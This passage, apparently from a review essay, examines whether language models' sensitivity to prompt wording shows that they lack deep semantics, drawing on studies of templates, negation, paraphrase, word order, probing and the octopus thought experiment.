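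How far an edit moves the model's hidden state doesn't seem to predict whether it will harm the answer. When Liu and Chu edited one to three words of a prompt, typos usually moved the hidden state the furthest, probably because they split words into unfamiliar tokens. Stray spaces, capitals and punctuation came next, followed by synonyms. But when Otmakhova and colleagues checked finished answers, typos did less harm than the average edit. The two results may not conflict, because Otmakhova and colleagues tested much larger models and some of their other edits changed whole sentences.

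Liu and Chu also report that in all but two of the smaller GPT-2 models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. This is a poor measure of brittleness if they used the score of the correct option, as in their main analysis. A model that was always right and always equally confident would give the correct option the same score on every question, so the questions would explain none of the variation. A template can also raise the scores of all the options by the same amount, which doesn't change their relative probabilities.

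### Hidden states that group by template

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, made the comparison missing from Liu and Chu's argument. Their models played a text game about household chores, choosing actions from prompts that gave the goal, a description of the scene, an inventory and a list of possible actions. The researchers put this information into four templates. Two were plain lists in different orders, one used XML-like tags, and one was ordinary prose.

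They then measured the cosine similarity of the hidden states, before any training on the game:

| Model | Different situations, same template | Same situation, different templates |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 0.992 | 0.376 |
| Flan-T5 780M | 0.998 | 0.469 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.995 | 0.552 |

The hidden states clearly group by template, not by situation. Sadrieh describes this as clustering by lexical similarity, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shared words. The templates also differ in order, punctuation and layout, and the two plain lists contain much the same words.

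After training on one prompt template, both Flan-T5 models succeeded in more than 90% of games with it, although the similarity between their vectors for different situations stayed at 0.99. They must have used the small remaining differences to choose the right actions, so the high similarity doesn't mean that they almost ignored the situation. Prompts in the same template share much of their text, so it isn't surprising that most of the vector is the same.

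The most useful result for Liu and Chu's argument comes from Aissi and colleagues' experiments with further training. When models trained on one template were given some of the others, their success rates fell by about 30% in the worst cases. For models trained on all four templates, success rates in the household game no longer differed significantly between templates. But their hidden states were slightly less similar across templates than before training, with similarity of 0.371 for the smallest model and 0.501 for GPT-Neo, so dispersed hidden states don't have to cause brittle behaviour.

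Pulling the hidden states together may still help, since training that did this worked better on a template the models had never seen. The models were also small and chose from a list of actions instead of writing free text.

### Splitting a score into interactions

A single distance can't show which parts of a question a template affects. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* tries to find out by dividing a model's score into contributions from groups of words. The score is

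v = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the correct next token. The researchers hide some of the words behind a placeholder, record v, and repeat this for every possible combination of hidden and visible words.

One of their examples is the phrase "green hand", which means a beginner. Suppose that a model has to choose the meaning of the phrase, and that its score for "beginner" is as follows (the numbers are invented):

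| Visible words | Score v |
|---|---|
| neither | −2.0 |
| "green" | −1.5 |
| "hand" | −1.8 |
| both | 2.0 |

On its own, "green" adds 0.5 and "hand" adds 0.2. Together they should raise the score from −2.0 to −1.3, but it actually reaches 2.0. The extra 3.3 is the interaction between the two words, and it reflects the meaning that neither has alone. For any set of words S, the general formula is

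I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

Here |S| is the number of words in S, and v(T) is the score when only the words in T are visible. All the interactions plus the score with every word hidden add up to exactly the original score. The paper also includes a second type of interaction, which takes effect when any one of several words is visible. For example, either "terrible" or "awful" may be enough to mark a review as negative.

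The number of combinations doubles with every word. A question asking which of four animals does not lay eggs has 13 words, including its answer options, so there are 8,192 versions to score. But most interactions are close to zero, and the largest 3% to 5% closely reproduce the model's score.

The researchers kept the questions fixed and made tiny changes to the template, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS" or a single colon with a double one. In the question about eggs, changing the capitals made a model switch from the correct answer, dogs, to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61. But the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs", which had supported the correct answer, fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

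The paper counts an interaction as unstable if it changes sign, more than doubles or falls by more than half. When a template change altered the answer, about half of the large interactions changed sign and only 3% to 7% were stable. In the case studies, however, 60% to 80% were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

This can happen because the score depends only on the total. Suppose four interactions of 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 and 0.5 add up to 2.5. After a change of template they are 2.2, −0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which also add up to 2.5. Two have changed sign and one has shrunk to a fifth of its size, but the probability of the correct answer is still 92%. Even if the total had fallen to 1.5, that probability would have been 82%.

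The researchers see these shifts as a hidden risk, and they may be right. But the formula would divide up any function of the words in this way, even one unrelated to language, so the exact match doesn't show that a model reaches its answer by adding up these interactions. Many of the scores also come from prompts with most of their words hidden, which are unlike anything a user would type.

The formula can also magnify small fluctuations. Calculating an interaction among ten words means adding and subtracting 1,024 scores. If each score fluctuates independently by a similar small amount, the interaction fluctuates about 32 times as much (√1,024), while an interaction between two words fluctuates only twice as much. The paper reports that interactions among many words are the most unstable and concludes that models represent complex patterns unreliably. Some of that instability may come from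 the formula rather than the models, although the procedure used to find a small set of interactions could reduce the effect.

To compare models, the researchers measured how much each large interaction changed between two templates, divided that change by the interaction's average size across both, and averaged the results. An interaction that triples scores 1, and one that changes sign always scores 2, the maximum. The 50 open models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Even the steadiest model therefore had large internal shifts, but models with lower scores tended to give more consistent answers.

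Besides size, fine-tuning and worked examples, the paper identifies the network's architecture as a factor. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. The dense models were generally steadier. The researchers suggest that a small change in the template can send a question to different sub-networks.

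| Comparison | Steadier model | Score | Less steady model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.47 | Llama-3-8B | 1.66 |
| Size | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 1.27 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 1.68 |
| Architecture | Qwen3-4B-Instruct (dense) | 1.48 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (mixture of experts) | 1.58 |

The two models in the last row use a similar number of parameters for each token, about 4 billion and 3 billion, so size is unlikely to explain much of the difference. For most models, the first worked example made more difference than any later one. The researchers think one example may be enough to make the task clear.

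None of these patterns is perfectly regular. The three larger OLMo-2 models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, all scored about 1.63, and instruction tuning made OLMoE-7B slightly less steady. All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among a few words. This may be because simple patterns are easier to learn, as the researchers believe, but it could also be because fluctuations dominate interactions among more words.

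### When two tokens are nearly tied

A small shift in the scores can still change the whole answer. Suppose a traveller asks whether a hotel suits families, and the two leading candidates for the first token are "Yes", with a score of 2.1, and "No", with a score of 2.0. If we ignore all other tokens, softmax gives "Yes" a probability of

e^2.1 / (e^2.1 + e^2.0) ≈ 0.525

and "No" a probability of 0.475. If a rewording moves the gap between the scores by 0.2 in favour of "No", these probabilities swap. They have changed by only five percentage points, but greedy decoding now picks "No" every time instead of "Yes".

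The first token then shapes the rest of the answer. In the training data, people who write "No" usually go on to explain why not. The answer that began with "Yes" may describe the pool and the playground, while the one that began with "No" describes the steep stairs and the noisy bar. A reader would think the model had completely changed its opinion of the hotel.

With sampling, the same rewording would hardly matter. If the distance between "Yes" and "No" is 1, brittleness as defined earlier is 1 with greedy decoding and 0.0025 with sampling.

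A clear lead prevents such a reversal under greedy decoding. If "Yes" scored 5.0 and "No" scored 2.0, the same shift of 0.2 would lower the probability of "Yes" from 95.3% to 94.3%, and the model would still choose it. Brittleness should therefore be most common on questions where the model is unsure. This fits Hua and colleagues' study, in which human markers found that correctness changed between templates far more often on graduate-level science questions than on school science questions.

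The size of the right answer's lead also helps to explain why no single template is best for every question. A template may widen that lead on one question and narrow it on another, and either change matters only if the lead was small. Sadrieh found that, on average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the particular pairing of template and example, not from some templates being better overall. The share was above 70% on some tasks, including judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

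Longer answers offer more chances for a switch. If a rewording has an independent 1% chance of changing each token that greedy decoding picks, the chance of at least one change in 200 tokens is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

For an answer of 20 tokens, the chance of at least one switch is only 18%. Real switches aren't independent, because near ties are more common where a sentence could go in several directions than in the middle of a word. After the first switch, the two texts give the model different contexts, which makes further differences more likely. But the calculation shows why two long answers to equivalent prompts will rarely match word for word, even if the model is very stable at each step.

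Most switches probably do little harm. A review that calls the pool "big" instead of "large" gives the same advice. Otmakhova and colleagues found that edits other than negation changed whether the answer was correct in only about 2% of mathematics problems. If 87% of those solutions had diverged, only about one divergence in forty would have affected the final answer. Switching an early "Yes" to "No", or the reverse, is much riskier because the text that follows tends to support whichever word was chosen.

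### Divergence from rounding alone

Two runs of exactly the same prompt can also diverge, even with greedy decoding. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s together first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

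Language models add up many products, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware and on how many other prompts the computer is processing at the same time. Many models also use a number format called bfloat16, which has only two to three significant digits. A score near 20 can change only in steps of 0.125, which is larger than the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" in the hotel example.

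Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They used greedy decoding and changed only the type and number of processors and how many prompts were processed together. The accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models write very long answers, so even a rare switch to a different token has many chances to occur.

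*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* assumes that greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input, but this is only approximately true. Researchers who compare two wordings should therefore run each more than once, even at a temperature of zero. Rounding can change a model's answer even when the prompt is identical, so a different answer doesn't have to come from misunderstanding the prompt.

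## What deep semantics is and how it is tested

"Deep semantics" can mean at least four things, and a text generator may handle some of them better than others. Compositional content is what a sentence says once grammar has combined its words, including who did what to whom, what the sentence denies and how many things it covers. Entailment is what must be true if the sentence is true. Reference connects an expression to a particular thing in the world. The speaker's intention is what the speaker wants to achieve by saying the sentence. Any of these can change when the wording barely changes, or stay the same when nearly all the wording changes.

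| Kind of meaning | Similar wording, different meaning | Different wording, same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional content | "The nurse called the doctor." / "The doctor called the nurse." | "The nurse called the doctor." / "The doctor got a phone call from the nurse." |
| Entailment | "Ann managed to book a room." / "Ann wanted to book a room." | "Every room was taken." / "The hotel had no vacancies." |
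| Reference | "We're flying to Paris, France." / "We're flying to Paris, Texas." | "Jupiter is out tonight." / "You can see the largest planet this evening." |
| Speaker's intention | "Can you pass the salt?" / "Can you pass the exam?" | "It's freezing in here." / "Please close the window." |

Ann has a room if she managed to book one, but she may not if she only wanted to. The question about the salt is normally a request, while the question about the exam is about ability. The last pair depends on the situation, since a remark about the cold is a request only if someone nearby can close the window.

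Two statements can also share one of these kinds of meaning but not another. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (Chaturvedi, Bhar and colleagues, 2024) compares the statement that a plan will save two thirds of a population with the statement that one third will die under it. Both are true in the same circumstances, but people who hear the first will probably discuss how to carry out the plan, and people who hear the second will look for alternatives. A model that predicts what people write next should therefore continue the two statements differently.

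### Why a test needs two halves

A test of deep semantics has to check that the output keeps its meaning when only the form of the input changes, and that it changes correctly when the meaning of the input changes. Either check is easy to pass alone. A model that always answers yes passes the first. A model that switched between yes and no whenever a single letter changed would do well on edits that reverse the right answer, because if its original answer was right, its new answer would be right too.

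Separate accuracies for original and edited passages can also make a model seem more sensitive to the edits than it is. Chaturvedi and colleagues took 159 yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether two people or things had something in common, and edited the passages to reverse the answers. BERT-base, a small model from 2018, got 69% right with the original passages and 39% with the edited ones. A model that always gave the same answer to both versions of a question would get exactly one right in each pair, so its two accuracies would add up to 100%. BERT-base's add up to 108%, and it got both versions right in only 9% of pairs, so it almost always gave the same answer despite the edit.

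Bhat and Parthasarathy (2020), in *How Effectively Can Machines Defend Against Machine-Generated Fake News?*, found that two detectors of machine-written news failed both checks. When they distorted the figures in a quarter of the sentences in real articles, the detectors flagged at most 0.2% of the articles as fake. When they made small edits to machine-written articles without changing the meaning, such as splitting long sentences, the detectors correctly identified only about 20% of them. However, the developers had trained these detectors to recognise who wrote an article, not whether it was true, and a journalist's article is still mostly the journalist's work after someone changes the numbers. Failing both checks is therefore evidence that a system lacks semantics only if its task required semantics.

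### Passages with the answer removed or reversed

The main experiment by Chaturvedi and colleagues used CoQA, a collection of stories with questions, in which annotators had marked the words that support each answer. The researchers ended each story at the supporting sentence and then deleted that sentence. In one story, a kitten called Cotton lives in a barn but is not alone there. After the deletion, nothing in the story indicates whether she lives alone, but the model XLNet still answered that she did not.

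With the supporting sentence in place, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each tested in two sizes, gave the expected answer to 67–79% of questions. Without it, they still gave the same answer to 44–58%. This suggests that the models often didn't need the sentence that was supposed to justify their answer.

However, the design made those answers easier to give. Most answers in CoQA are words copied from the story, so when a deletion removed those words, the researchers put them back as a fragment. In their example, Alan works in an office and goes to a park after work, and the edited story reads "Alan works in an office. park." A person asked where Alan goes after work might well say the park too. On a second dataset, HotpotQA, the larger RoBERTa model gave the expected answer more often after the deletion (70%) than before it (65%), presumably because the fragment pointed to the answer.

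The researchers also tried a fairer version, in which GPT-3.5 wrote a complete sentence around the missing words. On CoQA, the RoBERTa models still gave the original answer to about 30% of questions, and the BERT and XLNet models to 42–46%. Another likely cause of these errors is that "unknown" was the right answer to only about 1% of the CoQA training questions, so training did little to teach the models when to decline.

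Further training supports this explanation. When the researchers also trained the models on stories with deletions, with "unknown" as the correct response, the models gave the original answer to only 5–6% of such questions and lost little accuracy on intact stories. But the larger BERT model still gave the original answer 33% of the time when that answer appeared in a complete sentence, so it had probably learned, in part, to recognise the stray fragment. Both RoBERTa models stayed at about 6%, so they seem to have learned something more general.

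For another 275 yes-or-no questions from CoQA, the researchers rewrote the supporting text to reverse the answer. RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 94% to 73%, and the accuracy of text-davinci-003, a generator OpenAI released in 2022, fell from 94% to 62%.

Chaturvedi and colleagues call this a negation intervention, but few of the edits simply added or removed "not". One edit, to a story about a crime, replaced a door that someone had apparently kicked in with an open door, so the household might have invited the killers in. The expected answer to whether anyone broke in changed from yes to no. The new text makes a break-in less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the question tests what a reader would infer more than what the text entails.

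They report that the models generally coped with the roughly 25 questions where the only change was a "no" or "not", but their counts don't show that these questions were easier. RoBERTa-large failed to switch its answer on 6 of them and on 67 of the other 250, about a quarter of each group.

They also asked about sentences such as "The blue car was standing in front of a red house." The larger BERT model answered 95% of questions like "Was the car red?" correctly, but only 77% of questions like "Was there a red car?" Replacing "there" with "the" made the second question ungrammatical but raised accuracy to 98%. The model could clearly match colours to objects, but its answer also depended on a word irrelevant to the match. text-davinci-003 made no outright errors on either version, although it sometimes answered "not necessarily" when the answer was no.

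### Rewordings and shuffled words in entailment tests

Textual entailment should be a good test of meaning, because the right label for a pair of sentences depends on what they say. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested six models trained to classify whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair that a model had labelled correctly, they used a language model to write five paraphrases of the second sentence. They kept a paraphrase only if the model under test labelled it and the original sentence as entailing each other. Two people checked a sample of 100 paraphrases and considered 99% equivalent to the originals.

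At least one of the five paraphrases changed the label for 12.9% of pairs from the dataset the models were trained on, and for 23.7% of pairs from other datasets. The models had already classified each paraphrase as equivalent to the original sentence, so changing the label contradicted that classification.

These figures are worst-case rates over five attempts, although Arakelyan and colleagues describe them as losses of performance. If only one of the five paraphrases caused each failure, a single paraphrase would change the label in 2.6% of cases (12.9 / 5). The rate for other datasets also includes some very hard questions, which the models originally got right only 27–53% of the time. Guessing among three labels would be right 33% of the time, so many of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which are unlikely to stay the same across five paraphrases.

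Shuffling the words tests for the opposite fault. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences of each pair 100 times so that no word kept its place. For 98.7% of pairs, RoBERTa-large gave the right label to at least one shuffled version. This result means very little, because a model guessing at random among three labels would score about 100%. Its chance of missing the right label 100 times in a row is (2/3)^100, which is practically zero.

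When RoBERTa-large labelled the original pair correctly, it also gave the right label to 71% of the shuffled versions. That is far above chance, so much of its success must have come from the words rather than their order.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that people are much worse at this, because two experts scored only 58% and 38% on shuffled pairs. But they tested the experts only on pairs that RoBERTa-large had labelled correctly after shuffling, so the model's score on this sample was 100% by design. On the half of the sample whose original versions the model had also labelled correctly, the experts scored 65% and 41%, and the higher score was not far below the model's average of 71%. People can partly work out what a jumbled sentence originally said, and *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) notes that they can also read words with scrambled letters.

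The models could also learn to notice word order. When Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled sentences, the share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98% to 33%, with no loss of accuracy on normal sentences. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, made similar models more sensitive to word order by training them to mark shuffled text as invalid.

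Word order matters much more when a model has to predict words. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), two multilingual relatives of BERT and RoBERTa filled in missing words correctly 44% and 33% of the time. Completely scrambling the word order reduced both figures to nearly zero in every language tested. The insensitivity that Sinha and colleagues found may therefore reflect the entailment task, which can often be solved from the words alone, as much as it reflects what such models can represent.

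Today's generators can often recover the gist of a scrambled text without recovering its structure. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) used fixed expressions, which have only one conventional order, and found that models often explained the scrambled expressions correctly but failed to put them back in order. Whether this counts as success depends on which kind of meaning one is testing. Random shuffling is a poor test of compositional content because a jumbled sentence usually has no definite meaning. Exchanging "nurse" and "doctor" in "The nurse called the doctor" is a better test because the new sentence still has a definite meaning, but a different one.

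### Negation, roles and quantifiers in newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are old, and many only assign labels or copy answers from a passage. The best recent test of negation is in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* by Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026). They built about 105,000 examples by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions about facts, images and logic puzzles. For example, models asked what is not the capital of Spain often still answer "Madrid", though any other city would be correct.

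Across eight models, 37–71% of the originally correct answers stayed the same after the negation. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, both commercial models from 2026. When the models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city. They were more likely to repeat an answer if they had been confident in it.

These failure rates are large, but the questions are unusual. Hardly anyone needs the name of a city that is not the capital of Spain, and a user who typed this might have made a mistake. A chat assistant that is good at overlooking mistakes would then answer "Madrid", and that would count in its favour in a test of brittleness. Yoon and colleagues did screen the questions for ambiguity, so this can't excuse every repeated answer. Still, the results probably overstate how often a negation in an ordinary request would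 have no effect.

Accuracy also depends on how a sentence expresses negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy when the same negation was expressed with a prefix such as "un-" rather than the separate word "not". A model can therefore miss a negation in one form and handle it correctly in another.

Evidence is mixed on whether language models represent who did what to whom. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), Denning, Guo and colleagues compared 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with their passive versions ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and with versions that swapped the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the hidden states for the original sentence were usually closer to those for the swapped version than to those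 for the passive. People who rated the same sentences judged the passive to be more similar to the original.

But the exchanged version is closer to the original in wording and grammar than the passive is. As with equivalent prompts, the distance between hidden states is also a poor guide to what a model will write. Denning and colleagues chose models trained only to predict words, so their results don't directly apply to chat assistants.

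In their coreference test, Otmakhova and colleagues looked at answers instead. Swapping two people in a sentence, so that "Bob sued Bill" became "Bill sued Bob", changed whether the answer was correct in 31% of cases for BERT and 17% for GPT-5. Typos did so in 7% of cases for GPT-5, so swapping roles seems to cause some extra errors even in a strong model, though the samples are too small to be sure how large the difference is.

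Quantifiers such as "some", "few" and "most" have received less attention in recent models. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that process both images and text and found that they had the most trouble with "many" and "some" and did not match human behaviour in any of the languages studied. Instruction-tuned models did best with "a few". Children master "some" before "most", but the models showed no comparable advantage for "some". The task also involves seeing how many objects are in a picture, so it can't distinguish a model that misunderstands "some" from one that miscounts the objects. This makes it weak evidence about text-only generators.

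### Looking for meaning in the hidden states

A model might represent meaning correctly and still give a wrong answer, so researchers also examine its hidden states, the values it computes internally. They usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from those states, while leaving the model itself unchanged. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the hidden states must contain information about that property.

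Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used probes to look for representations of objects' changing states in two generators, BART and T5, which they had trained on texts such as instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. The probes could often recover what a beaker contained after several steps, even when the text never stated the result. The recipe network that Choi proposed in 2018 similarly tracked what had happened to each ingredient, but nobody had designed BART and T5 to keep such a record.

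A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the second is +1 if the nurse called the doctor and −1 if the doctor called the nurse. A probe can read the roles perfectly from the second number. But if the later layers multiply that number by zero, the roles can't affect the answer. A powerful probe may also compute the roles itself, since the hidden states contain information about the words and their positions, which determine the roles.

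Failed probes are hard to interpret too. Denning and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell whether two sentences had the same roles, using the difference between their hidden states, and had little success. But suppose a hidden state contains a number that is +1 when a man gives a woman some milk and −1 when the woman gives it to the man. The difference between two sentences is then 0 if their roles match and either +2 or −2 if they don't. A linear classifier divides its inputs at a single cut-off, which can't separate 0 from both +2 and −2, so it could miss even a very simple record of the roles. Denning and colleagues did find the roles in BERT's attention heads, the components that determine how much each word's vector draws on the other words.

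To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the output changes. Li, Nye and Andreas replaced parts of the hidden states so that the model represented a different beaker as empty, and the instructions it wrote next tended to fit the altered state. Yoon and colleagues averaged the change that negation makes to the hidden state of a prompt's last token, then subtracted this average from the hidden states of negated prompts. In Gemma 3-12B, this restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The model therefore uses a general signal for negation, but the signal may be too weak to overcome a strongly preferred answer.

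A model can also contain information about negation that another process overrides, so a wrong answer does not prove that the model failed to represent the negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied open models that often answered negated questions wrongly, and found components in them that handled negation correctly. Attention in the late layers favoured a simple shortcut. When the researchers disabled the attention modules responsible, accuracy on these questions improved greatly.

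Hidden states shared across languages are another sign of meaning beyond surface form, because translations may have no words in common. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the internal activity for smallness and for opposites was the same in all three languages, while other activity depended on the language. When they replaced the activity for opposites with activity for synonyms, the model gave a word similar in meaning to "small" in the language of the prompt.

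This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of meaning that isn't tied to particular words. But the prompts concern a simple relation between two words, so they don't show that the model is equally good at combining words into sentences with the right roles, negations and quantities.

### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that no experiment of this kind could show that a model trained only on text has learned meaning. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains only the form, so a model trained only on text has no data about that relation, however much text it is given.

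They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it becomes excellent at predicting how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

A may not notice during small talk. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it worked. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it can only send back something like the praise that followed earlier inventions. Finally, a bear attacks A, who urgently asks how to use a few sticks as a defence. Bender and Koller think the octopus would now fail, because it can't connect the words to bears or sticks. If its earlier replies made sense, that was because A supplied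 the meaning.

The octopus argument has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. The octopus learned only from two people's messages, whereas large language models are trained on many descriptions of bears, sticks and ropes, and current chat assistants can give sensible advice about a bear. Bender and Koller could answer that the person reading the advice still connects it to the bear. Their argument is about reference and intention, so good answers alone can't refute it.

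Some current generators also train on images, and most chat assistants train on people's ratings of their answers. Denning and colleagues excluded such assistants from their study because they consider those ratings to be information from outside language. The premise that a model learns only from form therefore no longer holds for many of the systems people use, although it's unclear how much images or ratings help a model learn what words refer to.

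Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill dispute the definition of meaning in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). They argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts. To understand "debt", for example, someone has to know how it relates to lending, owing and repaying, and debt is not an object anyone can point at. Two expressions can also refer to the same thing but differ in meaning, as "Jupiter" and "the largest planet" do. Text contains a great deal of evidence about such relations, so a model could learn part of what people mean by a word. Whether it has done so depends on how its internal states relate to one another.

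Chaturvedi and colleagues reach a similar position from formal semantics. They argue that a model that assigned the right probability to every continuation of a text would have to distinguish consistent texts from inconsistent ones, and so would have mastered entailment. They concluded from their experiments that the models they tested fell well short of this.

The disagreement is partly about which kind of meaning matters. Relations among concepts may be enough for compositional content and entailment, but they don't obviously explain how the word "coconut" refers to coconuts. Someone who thinks meaning requires reference can accept the results of every successful probe and still agree with Bender and Koller. But treating paraphrases alike doesn't require reference. If A often asked B the same thing in different words and got the same reply, the octopus could learn to give that reply to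 either wording without knowing what a coconut is.

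## Does brittleness show that deep semantics is missing?

When Arakelyan and colleagues found that paraphrases could change the labels their models gave, they concluded that the models had a limited understanding of semantic structure. *Embers of Autoregression* reasons in the opposite direction. Because language models train "on language but not on ideas", it expects them to respond differently to the same idea in different words. The argument from brittleness to missing semantics has three premises and a conclusion:

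1. A system that captures meaning represents paraphrases alike.
2. A system that represents paraphrases alike responds to them alike.
3. Text generators do not respond to paraphrases alike.
4. Therefore, text generators do not capture meaning.

The argument that brittleness shows missing semantics assumes that a system with deep semantics would represent paraphrases alike, and that a system responds alike to inputs it represents alike. The conclusion follows only if "alike" has the same sense in both claims. Identical representations do guarantee identical responses, apart from rounding and random sampling, but no useful system would represent paraphrases identically. A good system may well represent them similarly, but a small remaining difference can still reverse a near tie between two answers.

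### Why a good representation has to keep the form

Chaturvedi and colleagues formalize the argument, starting from the principle in formal semantics that replacing an expression with an equivalent one leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged. They call a model semantically faithful to a text if it gives the answers the text supports and gives the same answer to any two questions the text makes equivalent. For example, "Does Cotton live alone?" and "Does the kitten live alone?" are equivalent if Cotton is the only kitten in the story, but not if there are two kittens.

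This definition concerns answers, so it relates meaning directly to output and leaves out the steps in between. It works well for factual questions about a story, but many other requests depend on wording. If a user writes "The guests arrived in heavy rain" and asks for a rhyming second line, that line can end in "plane", but not if the user's line ends in "a downpour" instead. Someone checking a quotation needs the exact words, and a message saying that a relative "passed away" calls for a different tone from one saying that he "kicked the bucket". A representation that discarded these differences would make a generator worse.

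Chaturvedi and colleagues' own account of meaning makes it even harder to say which texts are paraphrases. On that account, their two descriptions of the plan that saves two thirds of a population arguably differ in meaning, so a model that continues them differently has captured some of that meaning.

A defender of the argument can therefore require only that part of the representation be the same for all paraphrases of a text. That part, m, represents what the text says, and the rest, s, represents how the text says it. This requirement is reasonable, and probing studies have found some representations of this kind. But meeting it no longer guarantees matching responses, because a model's later layers can use both m and s.

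### Knowing the meaning and still answering differently

Suppose a generator decides whether a hotel suits families from the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No":

gap = 3m + 0.2s

Here m runs from −1 for a clearly unsuitable hotel to 1 for a clearly suitable one, and s is 1 if the question is polite and −1 if it is curt. For a clearly suitable hotel, the gap is 3.2 or 2.8, so greedy decoding picks "Yes" either way. For a borderline hotel with m = 0.05, the gap is 0.35 after a polite question and −0.05 after a curt one, so the answer changes. The generator has recorded the prompt's information about the hotel equally well in both cases. The error comes from the 0.2 weight on s, which lets politeness affect a decision about hotels.

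Linguists make a similar distinction for people. Noam Chomsky separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it, which limited memory and distraction can disrupt. Most readers get lost in "The guest the porter the manager hired helped left early." With time and a pencil, they can work out that the manager hired the porter, who helped the guest, who left early. Getting lost at first doesn't show that they don't know English grammar.

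The experiment by Arakelyan and colleagues may show the same thing in a model. Whenever a paraphrase changed a label, the model was failing to apply an equivalence it had recognised in another test. This could be competence without performance. But the model may have called the paraphrase and the original equivalent because they shared many words, in which case it had little competence to begin with.

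Some models handle negation correctly in one component and override it in another. This is better evidence for hidden competence, because researchers improved the answers by disabling the interfering component. Without a test of this kind, any error could be excused as a failure to use knowledge the model has. If a model has the relevant knowledge, some change should bring it out, such as more time to reason or a different question about the same fact. Knowledge that the model doesn't use is little help to someone who has to act on the answer.

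### A machine that never changes its reply and a receptionist who tosses a coin

A machine that prints "Please ask at reception" whatever anyone types understands nothing, yet it isn't brittle, because rewording the input never changes its reply. This doesn't refute the argument that brittleness shows a lack of deep semantics, since that argument depends on understanding producing stability, not the reverse. But a new encoding could remove a generator's brittleness without giving it any semantics, or even by removing some that it had.

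A hotel receptionist who understands every question perfectly might still toss a coin when guests ask where to eat, because she knows an Italian and a Thai restaurant that are equally good. A guest who asks twice in different words may then get two different answers. Many studies test language models by asking each version of a question once, and someone who tested her that way might call her brittle. But her answers vary just as much when the guest repeats the same words, so her brittleness is zero once the variation between repeated runs is subtracted.

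Suppose instead that she counts the letters in the question and recommends the Italian restaurant if the number is even and the Thai one if it is odd. She now gives the same answer whenever a guest repeats a question, but often changes it when the question is reworded, so she counts as highly brittle. Yet she understands the guests as well as before, and both recommendations are still good. Greedy decoding can settle near ties in a similar way, because the wording slightly changes the scores. Researchers can't detect this by running the same prompt repeatedly, so they also need to know whether the question has one right answer.

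In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. All three independently answered a yes-or-no question about every text, such as whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat. They then put the same questions to seven open models using 64 prompts with different combinations of six components, including a definition, the classification rules and a cue to reason step by step.

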